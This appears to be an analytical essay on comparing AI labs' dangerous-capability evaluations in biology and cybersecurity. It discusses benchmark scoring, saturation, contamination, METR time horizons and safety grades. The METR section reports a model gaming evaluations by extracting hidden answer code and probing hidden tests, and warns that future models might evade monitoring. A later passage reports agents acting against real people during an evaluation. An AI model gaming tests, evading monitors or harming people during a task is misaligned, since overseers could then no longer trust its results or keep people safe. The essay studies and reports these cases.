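The virologists who set the human baseline averaged only 22.1%, although they answered questions in their own specialities with access to the internet.

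OpenAI and SecureBio report different scores for Astra. OpenAI gives 55.78% on its 322 questions, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct, which implies that Astra refused 7.33% of them. Leaving those out gives a score of 55.78 ÷ 92.67, or about 60.2%. SecureBio also leaves refusals out but got 57.8%, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the remaining 2.4-point difference.

Some of the gap may come from differences in the model, since SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint. The two testers may also have identified refusals differently. OpenAI uses automated probes to find refusals and also counts "safe completions", in which the model replies but leaves out the dangerous part.

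Chance could also explain the gap. OpenAI's two percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of questions, and the test gives no partial credit, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs. Both percentages are consistent with five runs, which would mean 898 correct answers and 118 refusals out of 1,610. If SecureBio ran the test only once, random variation between runs could typically shift its score by as much as 2.8 points.

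Anthropic's results show that a benchmark's set-up can change which model scores higher. The company recently updated its version of the VCT so that newer models could use their reasoning and effort settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the older version and 55% on the updated one, while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic doesn't consider these changes meaningful for its lower biology threshold.

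By the same standard, the gap between Astra and Mythos 5.1 isn't meaningful either. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, while Astra scored 57.8%, or 60.2% when refusals are excluded. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier helpful-only version because refusals had lowered the results. If the VCT score was one of them, Astra's 60.2% is the fairest figure to compare it with, but the two models still weren't tested in the same way.

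Larger gaps are more informative. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% when SecureBio tested it in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 47% in Anthropic's older set-up. Astra and Mythos 5.1 scored more than 10 points higher than both. No change of set-up described here changed a score in this format by that much, so Astra and Mythos 5.1 are probably better at these questions than o3 and Opus 4.8.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to place because Google DeepMind used the easier format, with one correct choice. No fixed correction can account for this, since the harder format lowered o3's score by 15 points and o1's by 24.

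OpenAI and Anthropic also compare their models' scores with different human results. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average, while OpenAI's indicative threshold is 31%. A model that scored 25% would meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. This difference no longer affects the leading models, which score more than twice the experts' average.

Readers could compare models more precisely if each company listed, by number, the questions its model answered correctly. They could then see whether two models with similar totals succeeded on the same questions or on quite different ones, and test whether a small lead was more than chance. The companies would not need to reveal the questions themselves.

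### Tests that share a name but not a method

Two ProtocolQA scores may not be comparable if they come from different question formats. The original questions are multiple-choice, and OpenAI turned 108 of them into questions with short written answers to make them harder and more realistic. A model that can't work out what went wrong in an experiment may still recognise the right correction in a list. Astra's 41.4% on the open-ended version therefore doesn't mean that it is less capable than a model with a higher multiple-choice score.

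A less obvious case is the test on altered shells of a gene-therapy virus. OpenAI and Anthropic both call theirs "AAV capsid packaging prediction", and both developed it with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, but the two versions test different skills:

| | OpenAI's version | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,000 sequences with measured results | No labelled training data |
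| What the model predicts | A packaging score for each of 1,100 sequences | The probability that each of 1,000 sequences will assemble |
| Help from other AI models | Data from a protein language model | One condition with a protein language model and others without |

A model that is good at finding patterns in data could do well in OpenAI's version with little understanding of the virus. Anthropic's test has a condition that provides neither a protein model nor a training set, and there the same model would have to rely on what it already knew about biology. Even if both companies reported a rank correlation of 0.5, the figures would measure different things.

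Testers may also use different graders, as has happened with SEC-bench Pro. The public grader runs the model's attack on the vulnerable program, a version with the flaw fixed, and the latest version. OpenAI added an AI reviewer that also checks whether repairing the relevant source files stops the attack. OpenAI reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer, but until every tester adopts the new grader, a better score could be due to a better model or a more accurate grader.

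The scoring rules for ExploitBench may make the gap between OpenAI's 100% and Anthropic's 54% look much bigger than it is. The benchmark has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It awards up to 16 flags for each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. OpenAI combines the flags from all five of Astra's attempts at each flaw and gives full marks if any attempt takes full control.

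Anthropic's 54% is the share of individual runs in which Mythos 5.1 took full control (222 of 410). Half of the runs were single uninterrupted attempts. In the other half, if the model stopped early, the test software prompted it to continue.

We can partly convert one measure into the other. In the uninterrupted runs, Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.80 of the 16 flags, or 74%. Combining the flags from five attempts can't produce a lower score than averaging them, so Mythos 5.1 would have scored at least 74% under OpenAI's rule. It could have scored 100%, because 222 successes are enough for at least one on each of the 41 flaws. If it had the same 54% chance of success in every attempt, it would have taken full control at least once in five attempts on about 98% of the flaws. Astra gets the highest possible score under OpenAI's rule, but the published figures don't show how far behind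 Mythos 5.1 would be, if at all.

In ExploitGym, OpenAI and Anthropic use the same 869 flaws but set different limits. OpenAI caps tokens and sets no time limit, whereas Anthropic sets a time limit. A slow model that uses few tokens would therefore do better under OpenAI's rules than under Anthropic's.

Both companies use an AI judge to check that a successful attack used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's tests, the model being evaluated always judges its own attacks. Expert reviews helped validate this method, but two models can still receive different scores for the same work if one is a stricter judge.

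### Saturation

On Cybench, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of Anthropic's 35 challenges and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 96%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both solved 100%, so the test is too easy to show whether one is more capable than the other. Anthropic has also retired CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, for the same reason.

In the spring of 2026, saturated benchmarks caused confusion about how GPT-5.5 compared with the April version of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, scores on many of the tests that people first used to compare them were already close to the maximum, so they barely showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. The gap became clear only with newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

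ExploitBench was useful for measuring the most capable models for only a few months. It appeared in May 2026, and by September Astra had a perfect score, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. If Astra's successor also scores 100%, this version of the measure won't show whether it is more capable than Astra. A stricter measure, such as the share of single attempts that take full control, could keep the same 41 flaws useful for longer.

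In biology, Ho and Berg found in mid-2025 that LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated but the VCT was not. The leading scores on the VCT have since clustered at 55–60%, starting with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Models may have stopped improving at virology, or the remaining questions may be unusually difficult or have disputed answers. Experts could find out which by rechecking the questions that all the leading models get wrong.

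### Contamination

OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench. In one case, the model used a flaw it recalled instead of the assigned one. The flaws that ExploitBench uses date from 2023 onwards, so recent training data may include detailed accounts of how to exploit them.

OpenAI responded by building an internal version with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while using many fewer tokens. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. Memorised answers may have raised Astra's score on the public test, but they can't explain its lead over Sol on the new one.

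The new version solves the contamination problem for OpenAI but isn't a common reference, because other developers don't have scores on it. It will also become outdated, because a model trained in 2027 could learn about the same 20 flaws from public reports. A later developer would then need a new set, and scores on the two sets would be comparable only if the flaws were equally difficult.

Tests held by an outside organisation avoid some of these problems. Dyno does not publish its measured results, and Anthropic sends it the models' predictions and designs to grade. OpenAI also uses Dyno's data. If both companies ran the same Dyno task with the same data and tools, they would share a biology test that neither could easily have trained on, though it would cover only one narrow skill.

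### What does a high score indicate about danger?

Suppose two companies tested their models on the VCT in the same way, and one scored 70% and the other 58%. The first model would be better at answering questions about virology experiments, but it wouldn't necessarily be more useful to someone who wanted to make a weapon.

Ho and Berg argue that these tests are better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. A model that does badly on basic questions probably gives an amateur little help, but one that does well may still fail to help in a real laboratory, where problems don't come with a list of possible answers. They therefore found no strong evidence in the 2025 tests that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, although they thought Anthropic was right to strengthen its safeguards when the company couldn't rule this out.

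They also think some tests are better proxies than others. The errors in ProtocolQA are artificial, and a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz. The VCT is more relevant because it covers practical knowledge that is hard to find online.

Even the VCT doesn't test physical skill at the bench or access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Sceptics consider both essential. Ho and Berg partly defend the tests, arguing that virologists don't seem to regard physical skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others and that many people already have access to a laboratory. I think this is a good reason to remain cautious, but a test score still doesn't measure how much an amateur would achieve.

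The developers largely accept the criticism. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reported that Claude went from below the experts' VCT score to comfortably above it within a year, but added that Claude couldn't yet do science on its own at an expert level. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* listed, among its aims for the following year, to better understand how AI advances "translate to actual risk." OpenAI and Anthropic both defend the tests as one part of the evidence, alongside expert red-teaming and uplift studies.

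Developers have also dropped or begun to phase out tests that were too weakly tied to real-world results. Anthropic plans to retire a SecureBio test in which models design DNA fragments that could evade the screening of DNA orders. The company is increasingly concerned that a good score doesn't meaningfully indicate that the DNA would work. The automatic grader could reject a valid design or pass one that would never produce a functioning virus.

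OpenAI retired a DNA design test for a similar reason. The test graded designs against another AI model's predictions rather than laboratory results, so a model could improve its score by copying the other model's mistakes.

Uplift studies show more directly how much models help people, and the results from Claude Mythos 5 are mixed. Anthropic used this model in an earlier version of the crop disease exercise it ran for Mythos 5.1. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. These results support the idea that a model with a high VCT score can supply specialist knowledge that a team lacks.

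In a second study, five teams of three people, whom Anthropic describes as non-experts, used Mythos 5 to develop plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least uplift in acquiring and producing the agent. Anthropic stress-tested the plans and found critical gaps in every one.

The troubleshooting skills tested by the VCT should matter most in production. Mythos 5 scored more than twice the experts' average on the VCT, yet the teams found it relatively weak at this stage. The study measured plans and the teams' own impressions, so it doesn't prove that the model would give poor guidance in a laboratory. But it is a good reason not to treat the VCT score as an estimate of uplift. All the leading models score far too high for the test to offer reassurance, and a lead of a few points is almost no evidence of which model is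 more dangerous.

Cybersecurity tests are closer to real harm, because an exploit that works in a test often works outside it. However, ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the model a known flaw, while an attacker usually has to find one that defenders haven't fixed. Two of Anthropic's other tests suggest how much this matters. Given known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 98% of trials. When it had to find its own flaws in up-to-date open-source software, it reached the top grade on only 17 of roughly 830 targets. Part of the difference may come from the targets, since some of the open-source ones may have had no flaw that would allow such an attack, and the Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences.

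The companies' verdicts depend on this distinction too. In the cyber chapter of its Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic places the model in the lower of the two tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework. Models in that tier help with known attack techniques but need people for large operations. Anthropic reserves the upper tier for models that run operations entirely by themselves and develop new offensive methods. A perfect score on ExploitBench wouldn't be enough to put a model there. OpenAI likewise based its Critical verdict on Astra partly on attacks that began without a known flaw.

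## What do independent testers find when they give many models the same test?

Independent testers find that OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models from the same few months often score close together, whatever labels their developers use. In cybersecurity, the results also support OpenAI's distinction between High and Critical. But the coverage has gaps, and the strongest models are often the hardest to measure.

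Government bodies run two of the main programmes: AISI in the UK and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US. Two non-profits, METR and SecureBio, run the others.

| Tester | Main tests | Models covered | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks | American and Chinese | Success rates, steps completed, time horizons |
| CAISI | Benchmarks in cybersecurity, software and other fields | American and Chinese | Position on one capability scale |
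| METR | Software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks | American and Chinese | Time horizon |
| SecureBio | Biology questions and longer biology tasks | Nine companies' models | Accuracy with refusals left out |

### AISI's hacking tasks and simulated networks

AISI has 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, each testing a skill such as web exploitation or cryptography. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

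These models form two close pairs, each with one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 between two models that it rated High in cybersecurity. Mythos Preview did almost as well as GPT-5.5 but had no equivalent rating, because Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

The order of the top two models is uncertain. AISI also reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5. The two figures for Mythos Preview may come from different sets of tasks, but they differ by more than the 2.8-point gap between the models.

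AISI uses simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test whether a model can link many steps into one attack. On the range "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview succeeded six times and GPT-5.5 three times, but this gap could easily be luck. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. A second range, which simulates an industrial control system, adds some evidence that Mythos Preview is better. AISI reported that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint solved this range in three of ten attempts, whereas GPT-5.5 had failed to complete it.

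The results are much clearer on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. It is a company network with no planted way in and has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. AISI developed its harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

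This matches OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings of Critical for both Astra models and High for GPT-5.6 Sol, and is good outside evidence that the two labels reflect a real difference in ability. OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Sol Critical, but AISI's Zero Energy report does not cover that model. Testing it on the same range would be a useful check on the rating.

AISI has also compared Claude Mythos 5 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new ranges and adds that neither model completed AISI's hardest range. If that range is Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra is better than Mythos 5 at attacking a well-secured network. That result would weaken the case for treating Mythos 5 as Critical on OpenAI's scale but wouldn't settle it, because a model can also reach Critical by developing exploits. Mythos 5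 dates from June, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 have similar results, but Anthropic limits its Mythos models to vetted users, while anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and remove its safeguards.

AISI also tests models outside cybersecurity. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing in several domains and concludes that models are rapidly overtaking human experts. This conclusion describes the whole field's progress, so it is less useful for ranking individual developers' models.

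### CAISI's common scale

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, signed agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it assess models before and after release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

CAISI combines results from many benchmarks with a method based on item response theory, which statisticians developed for human exams. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solve which tasks. CAISI explains in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that 400 points on the resulting scale correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task.

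Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, which is odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. On a much harder task, where the first model has a 1% chance, the second would have about a 9% chance. The same 400-point lead can therefore make a large or small practical difference, depending on the task.

A common scale lets CAISI compare models given different tests, but each estimate depends on the number and range of tests used. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. They used only one benchmark, ExploitBench, to place it on the scale, so its margin of error was wider than other models'. Its position would also misrepresent its other hacking skills if it were unusually good or bad at developing exploits.

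The raw results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) are easier to interpret. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models.

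Kimi K3 nevertheless completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. It would rank far behind the leaders by average steps, but an attacker who could keep trying might need only one success.

These figures show a clear gap between Kimi K3 and the US models, but they don't help rank OpenAI against Anthropic because the averages combine the leading US models.

The type of test can also change how far behind a model appears. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but like the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a software engineering benchmark that CAISI created itself. That benchmark's answers could not have been in GLM-5.2's training data, which may explain part of the difference.

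### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizons, like AISI's, measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long those tasks take human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each one. If one person needed two hours and another needed eight, the task would count as four hours long, because √(2 × 8) = 4. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

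GPT-5's 50% time horizon, for example, is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR would therefore expect GPT-5 to have an even chance of completing a task in its suite that takes an expert that long. GPT-5 would probably finish much sooner, because models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

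METR's tasks have clear goals that a computer can score, and the people who attempted them had no more background than a new contractor, so the figure does not mean that GPT-5 could do any two-hour office task.

A ranking can also depend on how reliable the model has to be. Suppose model A has even odds of completing a four-hour task, and its odds double each time the task length halves. At one hour, its odds are 4 to 1, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. Model B has even odds at three hours, but its odds quadruple each time the length halves, so its 80% horizon is an hour and a half. A therefore ranks above B at 50% reliability but below it at 80%. METR publishes both horizons, while AISI focuses on 80% in its cyber tests. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, within a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

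### What the time horizons show

Claude Opus 4.6 led METR's results in early 2026 with about 12 hours, followed by GPT-5.2 with about 5.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's estimates for GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were about 5.8 and 3.7 hours.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity but had not done so for GPT-5.2, although METR measured nearly identical time horizons for the two models. The rating could still be right, because METR's suite also includes software engineering and machine learning tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex may have improved mainly at hacking. But the new label does not indicate a general jump in ability.

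Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, and GPT-5.3-Codex was below High on OpenAI's scale for the same risk. But Opus 4.6's time horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5.3-Codex's. Anthropic's threshold is also harder to reach than High, so similar verdicts from the two developers do not mean that their models are similarly capable.

METR's and AISI's test suites can't measure the full abilities of the newest models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert. An early version of Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, even with a tight token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within the limit and the sixth when AISI removed the limit.

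METR (2026) had another problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. The time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| How cheating counts | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
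|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Sol would be slightly behind Opus 4.6 under the first rule and far ahead under the other two. Counting cheating as failure also mixes behaviour with ability, since a model might cheat at a task it could have completed honestly.

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is consistent with OpenAI's verdict that Sol was below High, the lower threshold, but METR ruled out only Critical.

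### SecureBio's biology tests

SecureBio's public dashboard scores nine companies' models on over a dozen measures and covers more than three years. SecureBio reports that the leading models have passed its human expert baselines. Its scores are among the best available for comparing developers in biology because one organisation asks the questions and scores the answers. However, the scores depend on how often each model refuses.

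In one assessment, SecureBio compared a pre-release model with earlier ones on tests of molecular biology and human pathogens. Only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher, and both had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. SecureBio excludes refused questions from its scores, so these two models were scored on fewer and possibly easier questions. For example, a model that refused 90 of 100 questions and got eight of the other ten right would score 80%. It would rank above a model that answered all 100 and got 75 right, though ten answers are far too few to show that it was better.

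SecureBio's results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI included in its system card, show how much a model's ranking can depend on the choice of biology test.

| SecureBio test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 57.8% | About 54% | Pre-release |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 65.9% | 66.5% | Pre-release |
| World-Class Bio | 61.6% | 67.6% | Pre-release |
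| Reproducing published biological AI models | 83% | 69% | Helpful-only |
| Advanced Screening Evasion | 0.728 | 0.726 | Helpful-only |

Sol's virology score comes from SecureBio's own report and is for a run without OpenAI's Codex harness. Astra's lead on that test could therefore partly reflect a difference in set-up.

World-Class Bio tests very rare expert knowledge. Astra may know less of it than Sol, but its refusals could also have lowered its score. It refused more often than earlier models on some of OpenAI's own biology tests, and if it declined questions that it could have answered correctly, leaving them out would lower its score. SecureBio had a helpful-only version of Astra but did not use it for these scores. The six-point difference could also be due to chance, which would be plausible if the test had 100 questions but much less so if it had 1,000.

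OpenAI rates both models High in biology, and the table doesn't clearly show which is more dangerous. Astra's clearest lead is in reproducing AI models. The two models score almost the same on evading the screening of DNA orders, but Astra produced the first response SecureBio had seen get full marks for both its strategy and its success at evasion. SecureBio's experts doubted the method's efficiency and reliability, so it might not work in practice.

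### Where labels and results disagree

The clearest pairs from these programmes include both agreement and disagreement with the developers' labels.

| Models | Developers' verdicts | Test | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Critical and High in cybersecurity | Zero Energy | Every completed run solved; none solved |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 | High and below High in cybersecurity | METR's time horizon | 5.8 and 5.9 hours |
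| GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview | Probably High; no cyber threshold | AISI's expert tasks | 71.4% and 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Both below their developer's AI research threshold | METR's time horizon | 12 and 5.8 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Both High in biology | World-Class Bio | 61.6% and 67.6% |

The first pair is the best evidence that a label can track ability, because it compares two models from one developer on a test that closely resembles the capability in the definition. The other pairs show that labels are much less useful for comparing models from different developers or when the test covers a broader skill.

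Google DeepMind's models are harder to compare in this way. METR has measured several of them, including Gemini 3 Pro, but Google DeepMind's thresholds depend on expected harm, and a general time horizon is a poor measure of that. Running Gemini 4 on Zero Energy would be more informative. If Gemini 4 solved the range as reliably as Astra, a finding that it was below Google DeepMind's cyber threshold would need a strong explanation.

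### How uniform is the testing?

The testers ask every model the same questions more consistently than developers do, but they don't always get the same access.

| Tester and model | What the tester received | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Final and helpful-only versions, with the model's full reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the published text |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, and two with safeguards | Question scores came from the version that could refuse |
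| AISI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning | Access for a short period | No time for tests in which the model acts as an agent |
| AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | A hosted version with its own safeguards | Hosting arrangements allowed only a few tests |

For the Kimi K3 comparison, AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' outer safeguards. They left Kimi K3's in place, which didn't skew the comparison because those safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The same approach would make a comparison unfair if a model had effective safeguards that its developer refused to switch off.

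Testers also disagree about what "the same test" means. For its time horizons, AISI gives every model the same simple scaffold and token limit, while METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trials on a small set of practice tasks. METR's method brings each model closer to its best performance, but METR might find a better set-up for one model than for another. If both methods produced the same ranking of models, readers could be more confident that the ranking did not depend on the set-up.

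METR's results can also be late or missing. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't promise to test every major model. As of May 2026, it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. METR publishes only estimates it is confident in, so a table of its time horizons may leave out the models that matter most because they are too capable for its test suite to measure.

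Delays matter because progress is fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Comparing one company's spring model with another's autumn model could therefore show a large gap even if the companies were equally advanced.

Finally, a tester's own methods change. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents had used their internet access during a cyber evaluation to act against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. These changes were necessary, but a model tested with free internet access in June might do worse under the new rules. AISI would need to retest some older models to separate that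 effect from real differences in ability.

### Could an evaluator inside two companies compare them?

Most outside testers get access to a model for a few weeks before its release. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreed on a scope of work with each of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

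METR is the only evaluator on both lists, so it is in the best position to compare the two companies. The comparison could be most useful for automated AI research, where the thresholds concern a company's own progress, which an outsider can't measure with just a copy of the model. METR could observe researchers at both companies, ask them the same questions and time the same kinds of work with and without AI. It could then judge whether Anthropic's models would count as High on OpenAI's scale, and whether OpenAI's progress would meet Anthropic's definition of a doubling.

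Embedded staff could also investigate whether models are hiding what they can do. In its report on Sol, METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might simply have learned to evade monitoring. METR thought evaluators couldn't check this in ordinary pre-release testing, which doesn't give them deep access to a company's systems.

The publication terms would allow some comparisons but could prevent the most useful ones:

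| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | METR, without an Anthropic veto | The evaluators, independently |
| What the company may remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Delays | None announced | OpenAI may request them |

These terms are better than those for METR's June report on Sol, which OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the report as formal oversight.

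Under the new terms, METR could probably publish a separate assessment of each company. A direct comparison would be harder because it needs matching details from both. If OpenAI redacted the amount of computing power used in a test, Anthropic's figure would be of little use for comparison, even if METR could publish it. If publication were delayed, both companies could also have replaced the models by the time the comparison came out.

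METR would also have to keep each company's secrets from the other. It could have separate teams run the same tests and pass on only the agreed results to a third team. The companies would need to accept the tests and the list of results to be shared before either knew whose model did better. Otherwise, the company with the worse result would have a reason to call the details confidential.

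## Can outside trackers put the findings on one scale?

Outside trackers can put some of the developers' test results on one scale, but not the developers' verdicts. Trackers have matched the terms in different frameworks, graded companies on their safety practices, and linked test scores statistically. Only statistical linking measures what models can do, and it works only if some models have taken the same tests under similar conditions.

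### Matching one framework's terms with another's

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes twelve companies' policies side by side, under headings such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. METR also counts how many policies contain each element, finding capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

A shorter comparison table might have a row for biological weapons that reads "CBRN-3, High, CBRN uplift level 1". This row shows that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold in this domain, and which term to look up. It leaves out who gets the model's help, how much help meets the threshold, and what the help is compared with.

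METR's entry keeps most of this because it gives the full wording. It also notes that Google DeepMind measures additional harm against a baseline without generative AI. That is similar to OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, which predate ChatGPT.

When two companies use the same word, it can mislead readers even if they have the full wording. Microsoft's policy, which METR includes, has four levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including High and Critical. The table applies OpenAI's and Microsoft's definitions to four biological abilities.

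| What the model can do | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Give some help to a PhD-level expert developing a known weapon | Below High, unless it also helps novices | Medium |
| Give a science graduate meaningful help to develop and deliver a known weapon | High | High |
| Make it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon | High | Critical |
| Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon | Critical | Critical |

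Matching the labels by name works for most of these abilities. But if both companies found that a model enabled people with few skills to make known weapons, Microsoft would rate it Critical and OpenAI would rate it High.

Comparison tables also go out of date. The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic rewrote two months later. METR lists "Cyber Operations" among the threats that version covered, next to "Cybersecurity" for OpenAI. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, but a reader of the table could easily conclude that both companies have one.

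A mapping covers only definitions, so it can't show whether a verdict was firm or precautionary, or how hard the developer tried to get the model's best performance. It is most useful for finding which definitions to read together.

### Grading the companies

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts assessed nine AI companies. They considered 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. They graded each company from A to F in each domain against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades.

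| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Meta came fourth with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

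The letter grades are coarse. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed the 2.3 points that correspond to a C+ by only 0.02, so the fall could reflect a very small change in its score.

Risk assessment is the most relevant domain for comparing dangerous capabilities. Its six indicators cover the company's dangerous capability tests, elicitation, human uplift trials, independent review, external testing and rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. A company gets credit for testing well, whatever the tests find. The institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead in this domain but gives all three developers the same letter grade.

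Other indicators have even less to do with how dangerous a model is. They include watermarking, user privacy and whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

Suppose one company carefully tests its model, finds that it can break into well-defended systems, publishes the results and guards the model well. Another company has a much weaker model and doesn't test it at all. The first company deserves the better grade, even though its model has the more dangerous capabilities. In the index, for example, Anthropic has the highest grade, and the institute's introduction describes Anthropic's Mythos as having an unprecedented ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

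Grades are more useful for deciding how much to trust a reassuring result. The reviewers gave xAI a D- for risk assessment, and the institute criticised it for having no data on automated AI research. If xAI announced that its models were below every threshold, readers would have less reason to believe it than they would a company with thorough tests.

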